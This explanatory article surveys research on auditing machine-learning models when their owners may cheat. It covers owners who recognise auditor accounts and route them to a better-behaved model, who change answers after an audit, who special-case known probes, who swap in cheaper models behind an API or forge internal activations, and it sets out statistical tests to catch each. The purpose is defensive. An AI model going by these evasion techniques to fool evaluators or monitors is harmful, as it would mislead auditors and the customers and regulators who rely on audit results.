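MLCommons warned, in notes on an early version of its benchmark, that a good result means only that the test found no critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to judge, so they don't look much like what real users type. MLCommons also reported considerable variance in the results, partly because an automatic judge makes mistakes on subjective questions. AVERI's human scoring addresses some of the judging errors, but running the test in an enclave doesn't make the prompts more realistic.

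*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the top, that their scores no longer distinguish them. This finding raises doubt about how much secrecy helps, because private benchmarks should last longer if leaked questions are the main cause of saturation.

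One explanation is that models are improving quickly, so a test of fixed difficulty becomes too easy whether or not anyone has seen it. Another is that developers train on similar questions, which they can do without a leak. Private benchmarks may also have differed from public ones from the start, for example in difficulty or subject, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy.

Saturation isn't necessarily a bad sign for auditors. If every insurer's model decides 97% of hidden claims correctly, the test is no longer useful for ranking them, but they have all met a 95% standard. If the claims were published, a model with the same score may be denying nearly everyone whose claim wasn't in the test. Auditors can't tell these cases apart by how fast scores rise, so the study gives them little reason to publish their probes.

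"Private" also usually means only that nobody has published the questions. Evaluators still send them to the owners' servers, often several times a year, and report detailed scores afterwards. The benchmarks in the study may therefore have been less secret than the word suggests. One pilot on one small model can't show whether tests last longer when owners never receive the prompts.

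## Catching an owner who answers auditors differently

Most auditors still send their probes to the owner's servers, often from an account that the owner knows is theirs. Without knowing anything about the probes, an owner that recognises the account can pass every query from it to a second, better-behaved model and leave customers with the old one, much as Volkswagen's cars switched to cleaner settings on the test stand. Researchers who study discrimination call this fairwashing. Most of their work concerns yes-or-no decisions about people, such as loans and insurance claims, rather than chatbots.

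### Repeating the old answers

An owner could also answer truthfully and change the model after the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) examines what an audit can still guarantee in that case. It assumes that the auditor keeps the answers and may repeat the questions, so the owner can switch only to a model that gives the same answers. An audit is manipulation-proof if its result stays nearly correct for every such model.

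In symbols, let μ(h) be the property that the auditor wants to measure in model h, such as the difference between the approval rates of men and women, and let S be the set of inputs it asked about. The auditor's estimate μ̂ is ε-manipulation-proof if

|μ(h′) − μ̂| ≤ ε

for every model h′ that the owner might use and that agrees with h on all of S.

An ordinary random sample can fall far short of this. Suppose an insurer has 400 claims to decide, half from men and half from women. The auditor picks 100 from each group at random, and the insurer approves 60 of each hundred. The estimated difference in approval rates is zero, which is a reasonable estimate for the model that gave the answers. After the audit, the insurer keeps those 200 decisions, approves all the other men and denies all the other women. It now approves 80% of men and 30% of women, but an auditor who repeats the questions gets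 the same answers. To be sure that the difference can't exceed five percentage points, the auditor would have had to check 190 of the 200 claims in each group.

The auditor can do much better if it knows that the insurer uses a simple rule, such as approving every claim below a single cut-off somewhere between $0 and $10,000. The auditor asks about a claim for $5,000, then about one for $2,500 or $7,500 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After seven questions it has narrowed the cut-off to a range of about $78. The insurer can still move the cut-off later, but only inside that range, so the change would affect hardly anyone.

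Yan and Zhang extend this idea to other families of models. They found the strategy that needs the fewest questions in the worst case among those that don't use randomness, but choosing each question takes too much computing to be practical. Their randomised method is easier to run but needs somewhat more questions.

### Models that can fit any answers

The cut-off rule is easy to audit because it is so rigid. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, looked at the other extreme, where the owner's models can fit any set of answers at all. One answer then gives no clue to the next, and the difference in approval rates can lie anywhere in a range of width

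2 − (q₁ + q₀)

where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor asked about. For the insurer with 400 claims, the width is 2 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, from 50 points in favour of men to 50 points in favour of women. Only the number of people in each group matters, so choosing them cleverly is no better than choosing them at random. The researchers named this theorem "No need to aim".

No real model can fit everything, so they also studied a toy model that stores a limited number of decisions and answers "no" to everyone else. In a population of 1,000, an auditor with 100 questions gained nothing by choosing them well once the model could store more than 700 decisions. Even with 300 questions and a model that could store only 500 decisions, the best choice of questions left a range of about 1, half the maximum.

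Many large models that do well on new cases can also fit their training data perfectly, even when the labels are random. An owner of such a model wouldn't have to lie, because they could train it to give the recorded answers and pursue another goal everywhere else, as in the attack with forged training data.

Godinot and colleagues tested 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees. They used the exam results of 395 students, the reoffending records of 6,172 defendants and the incomes of 22,268 adults. Their simulated auditor queried the models on about 10% of the people in each dataset. On the student and income data, the range for the most flexible configurations came close to the maximum. On the reoffending data, no configuration was very flexible, and the effect was weaker.

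An honest owner would seldom pick such a model, because on the two larger datasets the configurations that predicted new cases best were also easy to audit. But an owner who wanted room to cheat could pick the configuration hardest to audit and usually lose less than 1% in accuracy. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the small student dataset.

That loss comes from choosing a flexible kind of model, and using the flexibility would increase the loss. An insurer that biased its decisions as much as possible would decide every remaining claim by sex alone and get many of them wrong. A milder bias would cause fewer errors, but the auditor would be no better able to rule it out. Requiring the insurer to commit to its model and prove that later answers come from it would remove this freedom.

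### When the answers themselves are false

So far, we have assumed that the owner's real model answers the auditor's questions. If a second model answers them instead, the auditor sees the same consistent, fair decisions that an honest owner with a fair model would show. Asking more questions through the same account doesn't reveal the switch.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes a method that tolerates some false answers. It assumes an owner who follows the auditor's running estimate of unfairness and starts to falsify answers when the estimate looks bad. The auditor can still get an accurate result by asking extra questions, as long as the owner falsifies each answer with a probability below one half. An owner who sends all the auditor's queries to another model can exceed that limit, so the auditor also needs information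 from a source the owner doesn't control.

### Checking against cases the auditor has already decided

One such source is the auditor's own data. The insurance auditor could pay independent experts to decide 1,000 old claims before sending them to the company. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) works out how far this can expose a dishonest owner. The paper mentions a study by Meta and outside scientists of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which drew criticism after it emerged that the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study.

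Their audit game has three steps:

1. The auditor sends all its questions at once, and the owner can tell that they come from an auditor.
2. The owner works out what its real model would answer, changes some of the answers if it likes, and sends them back.
3. The auditor checks whether the answers treat the two groups equally, and whether they are accurate enough to have come from a model that somebody would really use.

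The owner's most efficient manipulation is to change as few answers as possible. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 claims are from men and 500 are from women, and the insurer's model approves 300 of the men's and 200 of the women's. The approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, and each changed answer closes the gap by 0.2 points, so the insurer has to change 100 answers to close it, for example by approving 100 more of the women's claims.

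Those changes may make the answers less accurate. Suppose the insurer's real model disagrees with the experts on 120 claims, and the auditor accepts up to 150, based on how well the best available models do. If the model had decided all 100 changed claims correctly, the disagreements rise to 220 and the auditor becomes suspicious. But if it had 40 of them wrong, the changes correct those 40 and make the other 60 wrong, so the total rises only to 140. A careful owner will therefore change borderline decisions, where its model is most likely to have been wrong.

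The owner has to see the claims but must not see the experts' decisions. If the experts approved 275 men and 225 women, an insurer that knew their decisions could copy them and change just 50 to make the approval rates equal. It would then look both fair and unusually accurate. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an owner who knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that pass both checks, so the auditor can't use a public dataset for this test.

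They also calculate the chance of catching the owner in a geometric model. Each list of n answers is a point in n-dimensional space, and the auditor accepts any list within a distance τ of the right answers. Let δ be the distance from the right answers to the nearest list that treats the groups equally. If the owner's real answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the acceptable region, then

Pr(caught) = 1 − (1/Wₙ) [ ∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2) ]

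where the integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ/τ), and Wₙ is the same integral from 0 to π/2. (The published formula has a minus sign instead of the plus, but the volumes in its proof require a plus. With two answers and δ half as large as τ, the minus sign would give a probability of 1.16.)

If δ equals τ, the auditor always catches the owner. If δ is zero, the auditor never does, because the right answers already treat the groups equally and an owner who hides its unfairness also moves its answers closer to them.

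Between those extremes, the formula probably overstates the chance of catching the owner. With 1,000 answers, it gives a 98% chance even if δ is only a tenth of τ. Nearly all the volume of a 1,000-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so the calculation in effect assumes that the owner's real model is barely accurate enough to be acceptable. A more accurate model leaves the owner more room to change answers.

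The experiments were less encouraging for auditors. Two of them used models that predicted from Minnesota census records whether a person had a job, and compared white people with everyone else. The other two used a small neural network that judged from photos of celebrities whether they were smiling or had high cheekbones, and compared men with women. The researchers faked the answers with four standard methods for repairing unfair models. Leaving aside the accuracy check, an owner could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups, nearly always all of the original unfairness.

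Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then added the accuracy check, with the limit set at the error rate of the best model they had trained for each task, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. For smiling, the unfairness that an owner could hide fell to zero as the audit grew. Smiling is easy to recognise in a photo, so good models all have similar error rates and the auditor can set a strict limit. For high cheekbones and for both employment models, an owner could still hide some unfairness.

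An honest owner can also fail the check. An insurer that had repaired its model and used the repaired version for every customer might send the same answers as one that had faked them. The theory rules this out by assuming that an honest owner's model is always accurate enough to pass. A real auditor can't assume that, so it should treat a failed accuracy check as a reason to investigate, not as proof of lying.

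### What it costs to expect cheating

In *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) argue that auditors should assume from the start that the owner may cheat. The auditor's aim of an accurate assessment often conflicts with the owner's aim of making money. Yet much auditing research still takes the model's answers at face value. Many supposedly black-box audits also depend on inside knowledge, such as what kind of data the owner trained the model on.

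An auditor that stops trusting the answers needs other information, such as which family of models the owner uses. It can then ask fewer questions, as in the search for the insurer's cut-off. But it usually has to get this information from the owner, who may lie about that too, and a method designed for one family of models may be useless if the owner switches to another. Le Merrer and Tredan therefore recommend assuming as little as possible about the model. They add that someone must be able to verify whatever the owner discloses, for instance through a legal right to data on the owner's servers.

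This is a demanding requirement, because an auditor with such a right might find it simpler to look up which model answers its queries. Statistical tests are more useful to auditors who don't have that right, or who need evidence before they can use it.

### Known probes against fresh ones

A gap between a model's scores on known and fresh probes is informative only if the two sets are equally difficult, which is hard to arrange afterwards. An auditor can plan for this by drawing 2,000 probes on the same day, using 1,000 chosen at random and keeping the rest secret. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance. If the model later does clearly worse on the secret probes, something has improved its answers to the used ones in particular.

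Accidental contamination or an honest repair can cause the same gap, but the old score is too high either way.

An auditor who has no new probes can reword the old ones, and comparing each reworded probe with its original makes small gaps easier to detect. Suppose a model answers about 80% of 1,000 probes acceptably, but passes 60 only in the original wording and 30 only in the new wording. The two pass rates differ by three percentage points, which could easily be chance if the two sets of probes were unrelated. But if the wording made no difference, those 90 probes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur only about twice in a thousand trials.

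As with MaxxBench's altered tasks, the new version may simply be harder. The auditor can check by giving both wordings to a model released before anyone wrote the originals. If that model also does worse on the new wording, the rewording probably caused the lower score.

An owner who expects this test can train on paraphrases, as the developers of Soofi S did by mistake, and the auditor will then find little by rewording the probes. The owner can't prepare in the same way for a reserve it has never seen, but it can keep the gap small by special-casing only as many probes as it needs. If the model's true rate is 94% and the pass mark is 95%, one percentage point is enough. The auditor would need about 8,000 probes of each kind to notice a gap that small four times out of five. But an auditor with that many fresh probes should base the verdict on them, which makes special-casing the old ones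 useless.

### The auditor's answers against customers' answers

If an owner recognises the auditor's account and serves it a second model, fresh probes don't reveal this, because that model answers them well too. The auditor has to find out what answers other people receive.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing the interface a platform provides for audits with a second source, such as what ordinary users see. A later revision cites the 2024 European elections, when researchers found that TikTok's official API differed significantly from its public interface. Such a difference can come from a technical fault.

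If the auditor could match every customer's case exactly to one of its own queries, a single contradiction would be enough to show manipulation. Usually the match is imperfect, because the customer's record lacks some detail or the system's answers vary, so even an honest owner will produce some mismatches. If these occur at a rate m, and a dishonest owner falsifies a share γ of its answers to the auditor, the mismatch rate becomes

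γ(1 − m) + (1 − γ)m

With 200 matched cases and m at 5%, an honest owner should produce about 10 mismatches. The auditor could flag any owner with 16 or more, a count an honest owner reaches less than one time in twenty. An owner who falsifies 10% of its answers will produce about 28 mismatches and almost always be caught. An owner who falsifies only 2% will produce under 14 on average and be caught less than a third of the time.

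But an owner who falsifies so few answers may still fail the fairness audit, and falsifying enough to look fair is likely to produce mismatches that reveal the manipulation. The researchers tried the combination on census income data, where their auditor guessed each person's sex from the name with 94.2% accuracy. With 750 queries, including 127 for the cross-check, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

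The auditor must get its estimate of m from an independent source, such as a census. If it accepts the company's figure, the company can overstate the innocent mismatches enough to hide its false answers. The company may also learn to recognise the accounts that the auditor uses to pose as a customer, and treat them as well as it treats the auditor. Answers that real customers pass on after using the service are safer, because the company can't know in advance which customers will pass them on.

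With a chatbot, the auditor could split fresh prompts at random between its official account and ordinary paid accounts. A gap between the two sets of answers would show that the two kinds of account get different treatment. But the owner might be testing a new version on some customers, or using different standing instructions in its consumer app, so the auditor should ask about these before accusing the owner.

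### A different model behind the same address

Companies often sell access to a model through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it prompts. Customers can't see which model replies, so the owner could replace the certified model with a cheaper one, perhaps only at busy times. To check, the auditor can keep a list of questions with the certified model's answers, called a fingerprint, and ask the questions again from an ordinary account. If each model always gives the same answer to the same question, and the replacement answers 5% of the questions differently, asking 60 of them will reveal the replacement about 95% of the time.

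Good models agree on most easy questions, so the auditor should choose questions on which they are likely to differ. Researchers have published many elaborate ways of doing this. In his doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot compared them with a simple method of his own, allowing each a 5% false-alarm rate. Most detected no more than the simple method did.

A different answer doesn't always mean a different model. Models choose words partly at random, and the same weights can produce slightly different results on different hardware. The auditor should ask the certified model each question several times to learn how much its answers normally vary, and should check whether the owner has announced an update.

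An owner who expects the test can store its answers from the audit and repeat them, a freedom Yan and Zhang described. The auditor therefore needs the certified model's answers to questions the owner has never seen. It can collect these in a secure enclave, but not on the owner's servers. The auditor could run a few thousand extra prompts in the enclave, keep the answers, and later send each prompt to the public service once, from an ordinary account.

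Access to the model's internal activity may also help. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers on artificial data with five features. For each query, they picked the most similar input on which the classifier gave the opposite decision with about the same confidence. They trained a detector to tell honest responses from swapped ones and measured its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

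With only the yes-or-no decisions, the detector did no better than guessing. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding the activity of its last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and still carries traces of it. Neither a larger detector nor more than about 100 queries per classifier helped much.

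In the simulation, the developer used the right model's real response to the wrong input, so the internal activity didn't fit the query. An owner who replaces the model can run the substitute on the auditor's actual query and hand over activity that fits. To catch that owner, the auditor has to establish which model produced the activity, which requires the certified weights or a proof tied to the owner's commitment.
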